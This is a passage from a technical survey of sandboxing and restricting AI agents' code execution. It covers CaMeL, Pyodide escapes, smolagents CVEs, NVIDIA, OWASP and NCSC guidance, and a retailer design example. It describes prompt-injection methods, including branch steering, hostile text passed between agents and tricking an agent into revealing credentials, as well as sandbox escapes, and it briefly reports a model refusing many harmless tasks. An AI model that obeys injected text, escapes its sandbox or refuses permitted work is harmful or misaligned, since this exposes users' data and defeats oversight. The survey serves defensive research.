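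A small language also lets software check a plan before it runs, which nobody can do reliably for arbitrary Python. Nikolaou and colleagues translate a CaMeL plan into a finite-state machine, a map of the steps it could take, and test it against rules about their order. Suppose a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, and a plan omits that step. CaMeL checks its policies only as each tool runs, so it might not detect the omission until the last step of a long investigation. The advance check detects it before the plan starts and sends the plan back to the planning model for repair. The check assumes a loop could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

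### What the restrictions cost

AgentDojo is a simulated office and home environment with tools for email, banking, travel and Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. Each attack pairs a task with a goal and plants the attacker's instruction in data the agent will read.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted the benchmark to teams of agents, in which one agent receives the request and delegates parts of it to specialists. The researchers ran each agent under CaMeL with no policies set, so the results measure only the effect of the separate planning. All figures are percentages.

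| Model | Tasks solved without CaMeL | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | Attacks succeeding with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its score fell only from 91.1 to 84.4 percent.

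With CaMeL, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became much safer but lost nearly half their usefulness. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on this test CaMeL reduced its usefulness by 13 points without making it safer. This result isn't a good reason to leave CaMeL out, because the attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt defeated every leading model. A program that contains no step for an attacker to trigger also provides stronger assurance than a model's resistance to known attacks.

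The researchers conclude that stronger models generally handle the restrictions better, but the pattern is uneven. On a second benchmark about industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost 5 points and Claude Fable 5 lost 21. Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this study, so it is not a fully independent test.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a less favourable result from an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on the original, single-agent AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own defence. CaMeL may not perform at its best when competitors have adapted it, but the direction of the result agrees with the others.

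Most of the failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the planning model had to write the program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it opens a file and finds an unexpected problem, but a CaMeL program can run only the steps already in it. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague has requested by email, the planning model can't write the program, since the steps are in the email. Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the program must process results that the planning model has never seen.

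Planning in advance is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type. Their plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches to allow for pop-ups, failed clicks and programs that might already be open, compared with an average of about 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo. Leading models kept at most 57 percent of their performance under the adapted system, although some small open models improved.

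*INFUSE* (2026) describes a trial of a simpler approach meant to avoid these drawbacks, which keeps an ordinary agent and adds only a policy check. A rule derived from the user's request controlled the agent's shell commands. With five models, any reduction in successful attacks was indistinguishable from chance. The trial did not port all of CaMeL, so the result doesn't count against the full design. One likely reason the check failed is that a shell command is a program in a single string, which is harder for a policy to check than a separate field such as `recipient`.

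### What untrusted data can still influence

CaMeL fixes the possible steps, but which of them run can depend on data. Foerster and colleagues call an attack that manipulates this choice "branch steering". For example, a plan for browsing the web might include the step "if there is a cookie notice, close it". An advertiser can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice, so that the agent clicks on it. The planning model wrote that step, so no new instruction has entered the program. A policy is little help, because the same click can close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

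The tags can miss this kind of influence as well. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't always follow a dependency through a condition. Consider this fragment:

```
reply = "no"
if "urgent" in email:
    reply = "yes"
```

If the email doesn't contain the word, the last line never runs and `reply` may keep its trusted tag, even though its value still depends on what the sender wrote. Garby and colleagues also object that CaMeL retries failed plans, because each failure can reveal something about the hidden data. They propose a small language in which they can prove how untrusted data affects results.

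Teams of agents create another gap, which accounts for every successful attack on CaMeL in the table. In one case, a user asks for feedback on two people's websites. The coordinating agent's program inserts hostile text from a website into its message to the Slack agent. The Slack agent treats that message as the user's request, so its planning model follows the hostile text as a trusted instruction and sends a link to a third person.

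Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by splitting the message in two. The instruction is fixed text, such as "send a direct message to the recipient with the provided content", and the values are sent separately, where the receiving planner can't read them. Parameterised SQL queries use the same idea. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. No attack succeeded after this change, but GPT-5.5 solved 66.0 percent of the tasks instead of 73.2 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 26.8 percent instead of 42.3 percent.

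### Python compiled to WebAssembly

Some tasks, such as data analysis, need most of Python. For these tasks, developers can keep the language and use WebAssembly to limit what its programs can access. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browsers and servers can run. A program compiled to it works in its own block of memory and can affect the outside world only through functions that the surrounding software provides. Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly.

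In December 2024, NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* proposed using Pyodide to run the model's code in the user's browser, which also draws any chart the code produces. This keeps hostile code away from the server and other customers. The page may still hold the user's login session, so it is safer to run the code on a page without one.

Other developers ran Pyodide on servers or inside desktop programs, where no browser surrounds it. Tokarev and Pearl (2026), in *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, tested seven such products and found a way to escape the sandbox in each. The products blocked selected Python modules but left `ctypes` available, which CrewAI's denylist had also missed. Python code could use `ctypes` to call functions that the compilation tool adds by default, including some that run JavaScript in the surrounding program. The escapes relied on these functions,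 which the developers had not realised they were exposing, and left WebAssembly's memory protection intact.

An attacker's next options depended on the program running Pyodide. Node.js, a common way to run JavaScript on servers, normally gives code all the permissions of its process. Deno, an alternative, requires separate permissions for files, the network and starting programs, but this limits an attacker only if the developer withholds them. Hugging Face's agent framework smolagents had granted permission to start programs so that its agents could use tools.

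Four of the flaws received CVE numbers, with severity scores from 8.3 to 9.9. The workflow tool n8n moved Python to separate runners, and the spreadsheet program Grist switched to Deno with limited permissions. The maintainers of two other products changed nothing, because they think whoever installs the software is responsible for isolation. Tokarev and Pearl think that is reasonable for a library that states the requirement clearly. They recommend removing unneeded functions from the compiled interpreter and running it in a separate, restricted process.

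### Interpreters cut down and interpreters built up

WebAssembly was optional in smolagents. By default, the framework ran the model's code in a restricted Python executor inside the application's own process. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, this executor checked code before and during execution, but in version 1.14.0 an attacker could still use allowlisted modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) lists the flaw as published on 27 July 2025 with a severity of 7.6. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-5120* gives 1.17.0 as the fixed version.

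An approved function is ordinary Python, so it can give the model's code unintended access. The executor can check the lines the model wrote, but when one of them calls the function, Python runs the function's own code with all the rights of the application. Approved modules can also give unintended access because they hold references to other modules, as in PandasAI.

Five weeks later, JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025) described another escape from the same executor, which affected versions before 1.21.0. The escape used attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores, which the executor did not fully check. These attributes include the links from an object to its class. The problem is the same as with `order.total`, but in a much larger language.

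The alternative is to write an interpreter from scratch and add only the features the task needs. The software company Pydantic took this approach with Monty, released in 2026. Monty runs a subset of Python but is written in Rust, and Docs.rs' *monty 0.0.21* states that it contains no part of the standard Python interpreter and no way to call C code. A Monty program can reach files, the network and environment variables only through functions and folders that the developer explicitly grants.

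If the developer of a cut-down Python forgets to remove `ctypes`, an attacker can use it. Monty includes only the modules its developers add, so forgetting one can at worst make a legitimate program fail. Monty also starts in microseconds, according to its developers, compared with hundreds of milliseconds for a container.

CaMeL's interpreter is in between, because it uses Python's own parser but executes each part of a program itself. It also has less to defend against than smolagents, because its design assumes that the user is honest and that the planning model has read nothing hostile. A developer who accepts requests from strangers can't make that assumption, and should also run the interpreter in a sandbox.

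Monty is new, and its documentation describes it as experimental and "not ready for prime time". An error in its Rust code could still let a program escape the sandbox. *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, 2026) shows that Monty can run inside WebAssembly, which adds a second barrier. Neither barrier restricts the functions a developer deliberately grants. If one of those functions runs any SQL it receives, the model can again run arbitrary SQL.

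## Published guidance on restricting code execution

Anyone who builds an assistant with Python, SQL and file access has to decide which of these restrictions to use and how to combine them. Since December 2025, NVIDIA, several governments' cybersecurity agencies and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, have published advice on this. They broadly agree that the model can't enforce the limits itself. The reason, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is that current models don't enforce a security boundary between a developer's instructions and untrusted text in the same prompt. The advice differs on whether to keep command allowlists, whether an agent may remember a user's approval, and whether a container isolates code well enough.

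### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which covers coding agents. The team treats indirect prompt injection as the main threat, for example through a hostile pull request, a project's Git history or a reply from an MCP server. It considers three controls mandatory because together they block the simple attacks it has seen in practice.

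The sandbox must block outgoing connections except to approved destinations. Otherwise an attacker can copy out passwords and source code, or open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker run commands on it. NVIDIA also recommends sending name lookups only to trusted DNS servers, so that data can't leak through the lookups as it did from Amazon's AgentCore. This works only if the trusted server also refuses names that the sandbox doesn't need.

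The operating system must block writes outside the workspace, the folder in which the agent is working, because other programs run some of those outside files automatically. For example, a shell can run the commands in `~/.zshrc` when it starts, so an agent that adds a line to that file can later run code outside the sandbox. An agent that changes Git's settings can redirect a developer's data to an attacker's server.

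NVIDIA also says the agent must be unable to change configuration files, even inside the workspace. These include hooks, MCP settings and the instruction files that guide the agent's later behaviour. A hostile hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who clones it. NVIDIA does not want users to approve such changes through the agent, so they have to edit the files by hand.

These rules cover three of the four cases of deferred execution that Pillar Security found in Cursor and Antigravity. They might not have stopped the fourth, in which the agent replaced the Python interpreter, because the interpreter was a program inside the workspace rather than a configuration file. NVIDIA's recommended controls address that case by putting the whole editor in the sandbox.

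### Subprocesses and the recommended controls

NVIDIA recommends that the operating system enforce these rules because an application can check only what it starts itself. Suppose an agent asks to run `pytest`, a common test runner, and the application approves. `pytest` runs a test file, which starts a shell, which starts a download program. The application checked only the `pytest` command and has no control over the processes that followed. Seatbelt, the sandboxing feature of macOS, applies its rules to every process in the sandbox, no matter what started it.

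The mandatory controls leave some problems open, and NVIDIA recommends further measures for them:

| Recommended control | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| Block reads outside the workspace | Hostile code can search the computer for secrets |
| Run the whole editor in the sandbox, with its hooks, search tools and MCP servers | Many products sandbox only shell commands |
| Use a virtual machine with its own kernel | A flaw in a shared kernel can expose the whole computer |
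| Ask the user every time an action would break the isolation rules | An old approval can cover a new attack |
| Supply only the credentials that the current task needs | Sandboxed processes often inherit all of the developer's credentials |
| Delete or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Secrets and code from earlier projects accumulate |

None of this guidance addresses wrong answers. NVIDIA leaves users to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output, so an agent can follow every rule and still report an incorrect total.

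### Four permission tiers

A rule that suits one project may block another, so NVIDIA doesn't propose a universal list of permissions. It proposes four tiers:

| Tier | What it covers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical files outside the workspace, as listed by the company | The system always refuses, and no user can override it |
| 2 | Files in the workspace, except configuration files | The agent reads and writes without asking |
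| 3 | Specific operations that a task needs, such as reading one named key | The system allows them without asking |
| 4 | Everything else | The system refuses unless the user approves that one action |

Suppose an agent edits a source file, reads the key it uses to fetch code from GitLab, tries to change `~/.zshrc` and then tries to contact an unfamiliar website. The source file is in tier 2 and the key is in tier 3, so the system allows both actions. The company has listed `~/.zshrc` in tier 1, so the system refuses that change. The system asks the user only about the website, and a user who gets one question instead of four is more likely to read it.

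The key in NVIDIA's own example is a weak point, because any hostile code in the sandbox can read a key that the agent can read. NVIDIA's advice on credentials describes a safer alternative, in which a separate service called a credential broker issues short-lived tokens when a task needs them.

### What NVIDIA's testers found later in 2026

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of tests, mostly on agents that employees use through a chat system. In the most common failure, which was unrelated to interpreters, agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network. NVIDIA therefore puts access control first. It reports that agents were much harder to test when they ignored strangers.

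When an agent's outgoing network connections were properly limited, the testers couldn't open a reverse shell and had to do everything by talking to the agent. This slowed them down, because they had to keep the agent cooperative, get past filters on its replies and start again when it refused.

They still obtained passwords through the chat. In one method, they gave the agent ordinary-looking tasks that were bound to produce errors, then led it to believe that its credentials were the cause, and it displayed them. A firewall can't prevent this, because the chat is a permitted connection. NVIDIA therefore advises against putting credentials in environment variables when an agent can run commands. Developers commonly put them there to avoid writing them to disk, and the agents at Hugging Face got their first credentials from environment variables.

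Package installation was another reliable route to code execution, because a request to install a library looks routine but the package can run its own code during installation. NVIDIA found that models reviewing commands tend to accept `npm install` and `pytest`, since programmers need both often. It recommends installing only from validated package repositories and blocking installation from arbitrary web addresses.

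NVIDIA now advises developers to avoid command-line tools where they can, and to let agents write only to places from which nothing gets executed. The second rule is hard to enforce. Linux can block programs stored in a given folder from starting, but a Python interpreter stored elsewhere can still run a script from that folder, because Linux treats the script as an ordinary file that Python reads.

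### OWASP's entry on unexpected code execution

OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 specialists. The fifth entry, ASI05, is "Unexpected Code Execution". Sotiropoulos (2026), who helps to lead the project, defines it in *Agentic Security* as unsafe code generation, deserialisation or shell execution triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs.

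His example is Auto-GPT, an early agent that worked through tasks on its own. The agent opens a web page that an attacker controls and follows an instruction there to download and run a script, which executes the attacker's commands in the agent's Docker container. The commands then exploit mistakes in the container's configuration to reach the host. In its announcement, OWASP (2025) also cites Auto-GPT as an example of the kind of incident that prompted the entry.

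Velida, in *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents*, quotes the entry's mitigations and applies them to his own software. They include:

- validating what the model produces before other software uses it, as in OWASP's separate entry on improper output handling
- keeping agents away from production systems, and testing generated code before it gets there
- banning `eval` in production agents in favour of safe interpreters, and tracking where untrusted data goes in generated code
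- running code in containers, never as the administrator, with limits on the network and a dedicated working folder
- separating sessions from one another, refusing to run when something fails, and checking code between the step that generates it and the step that executes it
- requiring human approval for runs with extra privileges, and keeping the list of automatically approved actions under version control

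Velida adds that static analysis and runtime monitoring are both useful. His agent answers questions about his health data and has twelve tools, none of which runs code or changes anything. ASI05 still applies, because the tools use text that the model wrote. One tool takes a date, and the program rejects any text that doesn't parse as one. Another rejects periods longer than 365 days, so the model can't request an unlimited amount of data. The three-rule calculator uses the same method, but the language here is even smaller. Dates are easy to validate, and validation helps much less when a tool's argument is a whole Python program.

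OWASP's entry gives mcp-run-python, which runs Python through Pyodide, as an example of a sandbox. Tokarev and Pearl later escaped from all seven Pyodide-based products they tested. A developer could still use such a tool inside a container, but shouldn't treat it as a replacement for one.

### Improper output handling

*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from OWASP's older list for language-model applications, covers output that an application passes to other components without enough checking. Its examples include model output used in `eval` or a shell, a database query, a file path, an email template and a web page. OWASP advises treating the model like any other user and validating its output as strictly as text from a stranger.

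The entry also recommends parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output. These queries would not help in one of OWASP's scenarios, in which a user asks a chatbot for a query that deletes every table, because the model writes the whole query.

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that improper output handling fell to tenth place in the 2026 edition of the list, while excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose to third. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents. The lower rank is a poor reason to neglect improper output handling, because the two categories overlap. For example, a database account with too many rights is a case of excessive agency and also makes unchecked SQL dangerous. The ranking also compares risks across all applications, so a developer can't use it to judge how serious an `eval`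 call is in a particular one.

### Government advice

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) recommends that organisations manage the risks of agents within their existing security models. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the agencies oppose giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and would ideally limit them to low-risk tasks. Many companies already use agents for riskier tasks, so they also need advice on containing agents.

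The NCSC gave more technical, interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Formal guidance will replace it. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants agents always to work in a sandbox, with network access denied by default where possible. The NCSC also warns against relying on a model's built-in safeguards.

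The NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from an agent that can connect to anything to one that has no external network access and uses a locally hosted model. An agent that uses a cloud model always needs at least one connection out of its sandbox, because it must send the model the text it is working on. The NCSC grades computing on a similar scale, from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to one that has dedicated hardware.

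These scales let an organisation match the restrictions to the possible harm, whereas NVIDIA sets the same minimum for every coding agent. But a scale also lets an organisation pick a low level and claim to be following the advice.

The NCSC pays more attention than NVIDIA to what happens after the restrictions fail. It wants each agent to have its own identity and logs that are tamper-proof where possible. An organisation should also be able to stop an agent immediately, which may mean cutting off its network and its connection to the model as well as ending its process. The NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when people are available to intervene. It also wants outsiders to be able to tell whose agent is contacting them, for example from its network address. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency also recommends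 separating the agent's code from the service that runs the model, where possible. Code that escapes from the agent's sandbox then doesn't automatically reach the model server.

### Are command allowlists worth keeping?

In January, NVIDIA argued that a properly configured sandbox makes command lists redundant, because if the operating system prevents all harmful effects, it doesn't matter which program attempts them. NVIDIA kept the lists only as a backup in case someone misconfigures the sandbox. Trail of Bits also ranks command lists last.

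In later advice, NVIDIA is more favourable to allowlists and calls for a strict one whenever an agent has a command-line tool, in addition to an isolated environment and network restrictions. OWASP also accepts a list of actions that run automatically, provided the list is under version control so that every change is recorded and a colleague can review it.

These organisations disagree less than they appear to, because none of them recommends an allowlist on its own. Allowlists are most useful for agents with narrow jobs. An agent that only searches text might need just one program with fixed options, so a short list can block the rest. A coding agent can hardly work without `pytest`, `npm` or Python, and a list that includes any of them restricts very little.

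### May an agent remember an approval?

NVIDIA advises against letting an agent remember a user's approval. If a user allows an edit to `~/.zshrc` once for a good reason and the agent treats that as permission for every future edit, an attacker can later use the permission to plant code in the file.

The argument for remembering approvals is that people stop reading repeated questions, as Anthropic's experiment suggests. NVIDIA cites this problem as a reason for its tiers. Most actions fall in the tiers that need no approval, so asking every time about the rest should produce few questions.

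OWASP's version-controlled list and NVIDIA's third tier also grant standing permission, but someone writes each rule in advance, for a specific operation, when no agent is waiting for an answer. "Read this one file" is a reasonable rule of this kind. "Run Python", which many Claude Code users have approved, is too broad, because the next Python program may have nothing in common with the one the user saw.

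### Container or separate kernel

OWASP recommends containers with strict limits. In January, NVIDIA went further and recommended a virtual machine, because containers and lighter sandboxes such as Seatbelt share the host's kernel, which the arbitrary code run by a coding agent can attack directly. NVIDIA considers the virtual machine's extra delay modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. It ranks gVisor, which handles programs' requests to the kernel in a separate layer, between a container and a virtual machine.

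NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine but doesn't require one. In later advice, it accepts Docker, a virtual machine or its own product OpenShell, as long as the operator has hardened whichever one they use against escape. NVIDIA doesn't explain the change, but the later advice covers office assistants as well as coding agents, and many companies already run Docker.

The escapes in SandboxEscapeBench only partly support the January position, because the researchers planted every weakness. The flaw Yibelo found in KVM in October shows that virtual machines fail too. For a service that runs code from strangers, a separate kernel is still the better choice, since an attacker must get through another layer. For an internal tool with no credentials and no network access, a well-maintained container may be enough, because an escape is less likely when only trusted employees can supply code. That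 assumption is weaker if employees upload files from outside the company.

### How much of the advice has been tested

NVIDIA bases its advice on attacks on real systems, which are stronger evidence than opinion. But its testers write that a method worked "often" or "regularly" without saying how many agents they tested, and they didn't compare otherwise identical agents with and without each control. They come closest to a comparison when they report that network restrictions slowed them down.

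OWASP's list draws on incidents and expert judgement. Sotiropoulos describes a public consultation and a review board with members from Microsoft, Oracle and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. One board member works at NIST, the US standards agency, but the list is not NIST guidance. Expert review can catch mistakes and omissions, but it doesn't measure how well a mitigation works. The NCSC has experimented with agents and expects good practice to change as the evidence develops.

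Some individual controls have been measured better. Pedro and colleagues tested database permissions and query rewriting against their own attacks, and Anthropic measured how often users reject dangerous commands. The preference for a separate kernel, the ban on remembered approvals and NVIDIA's ranking of its controls are based on expert judgement, though the reasoning is sound. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also refers companies to established controls such as sandboxing and least privilege, which have a long record in ordinary software.

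### A worked example

Suppose a retailer builds an assistant that answers employees' questions about sales. It has three tools. `run_python` analyses data, `run_sql` queries a PostgreSQL database, and `write_file` produces reports for download. Employees can also upload spreadsheets from suppliers.

The designers meant to include two interpreters, Python and PostgreSQL. The assistant can reach several more:

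| Interpreter | How text reaches it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call parser | The model writes the arguments | Accept only JSON that matches a narrow schema |
| Python | `run_python` | Run it in a microVM without network access or credentials, and limit its time and memory |
| Shell, package installer and pandas evaluator | Python code calls them | Keep them in the same microVM, with all packages installed in advance |
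| File readers, including HDF5 and deserialisers | An employee uploads a file | Open uploads only inside the microVM, and refuse formats that can load code or refer to other files |
| PostgreSQL | `run_sql` | Use a read-only account, restrict it to the employee's rows, and set a time limit |
| Shell and Python behind PostgreSQL | SQL commands and stored functions | Withhold the permissions that start programs or call such functions |
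| Template engine for reports | The model supplies a title or a paragraph | Use fixed templates and insert the model's text only as values |
| The employee's browser | The assistant displays a reply or an HTML report | Neutralise markup and block content from other sites |
| The employee's spreadsheet program | `write_file` creates a table | Store every cell as text or a number, never as a formula |
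| Programs that run files automatically | `write_file` saves a script or a settings file | Write only reports, to a folder that no other program searches for code |

The spreadsheet program is easy to overlook because it runs on someone else's computer. Programs such as Excel can treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, even in a plain text table, and some formulas can send data to a web address. A supplier could put such a formula in an uploaded file, and the assistant might copy it into a report without the model detecting it.

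If Python could query the database directly, the microVM would need a database password and a network connection. The retailer can avoid both by running `run_sql` outside the microVM and copying the resulting rows into it as a file. Anthropic recommends giving an agent only the folders it needs, preferably read-only, and the retailer can do this with the input folder.

If a supplier's spreadsheet contains an instruction to collect customers' email addresses and send them to a website, and the model follows it, the database returns only the customers this employee may see. For someone in customer service, that could be thousands. Python's attempt to contact the website fails, but the model could put the addresses into the web address of an image in its reply. When the browser tries to load the image, it sends them to the supplier's server from the employee's own computer, where the microVM's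 network rules have no effect. Neutralising the image markup prevents this. OWASP also recommends a content security policy, which tells the browser which sites a page may load things from.

The next table applies the main controls to cases from research and real products. "Prevented" means the reported attack would have failed, and "limited" means it would have done less damage. The entries are inferences from the published mechanisms, not results of tests. Each entry assumes the control works correctly, acts alone and covers the process that was supposed to handle the text.

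| Control | Prevented | Limited | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat data strictly as data, without evaluating it or following references | vLLM's argument parser; both routes into Hugging Face | None | PandasAI; CrewAI; AgentCore; AWS's `COPY` flaw; Cursor's replaced interpreter; all the job-board attacks |
| MicroVM without credentials | None | PandasAI; CrewAI; vLLM; AgentCore; AWS's `COPY` flaw; both routes into Hugging Face | Cursor's replaced interpreter; all the job-board attacks |
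| No outgoing connections or name lookups | AgentCore | PandasAI; CrewAI; vLLM; AWS's `COPY` flaw; Hugging Face's template route | Hugging Face's HDF5 route; Cursor's replaced interpreter; all the job-board attacks |
| Read-only database account, restricted to the user's rows | AWS's `COPY` flaw; deletion and changes on the job board; reading other users' details there | None | PandasAI; CrewAI; vLLM; AgentCore; both routes into Hugging Face; Cursor's replaced interpreter; the false job advert |
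| No writes to files that other programs run | Cursor's replaced interpreter | PandasAI; CrewAI; vLLM; AWS's `COPY` flaw; Hugging Face's template route | AgentCore; Hugging Face's HDF5 route; all the job-board attacks |

The microVM prevents none of these attacks outright, but it limits more of them than any other control. Network restrictions would have missed the HDF5 attack because Hugging Face's service returned the secrets in its normal reply. The false job advert appears under "missed" in every row because it made the chatbot give a wrong answer using data that everyone could read, and no restriction on files, connections or permissions can detect that. Pedro and colleagues' LLM guard did stop it, and a guard is worth adding here as long as nothing else depends on it.

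With the microVM's network closed, the assistant can't fetch today's exchange rates or install a library for an unusual file format. The retailer could add a tool that accepts only a date and two currency codes and returns the exchange rate, which is safer than opening the network.

Both NVIDIA and the NCSC recommend checking regularly that a sandbox works as configured. For this assistant, a tester could run a harmless script that lists its environment variables, looks up a name in a domain the tester owns, and tries to write outside the output folder. The tester could also run a query that tries to change a row in a test table. The tester should also shut down the microVM service and ask the assistant for an average. If `run_python` still returns a number, the assistant has a fallback like CrewAI's and is running the code outside the microVM.
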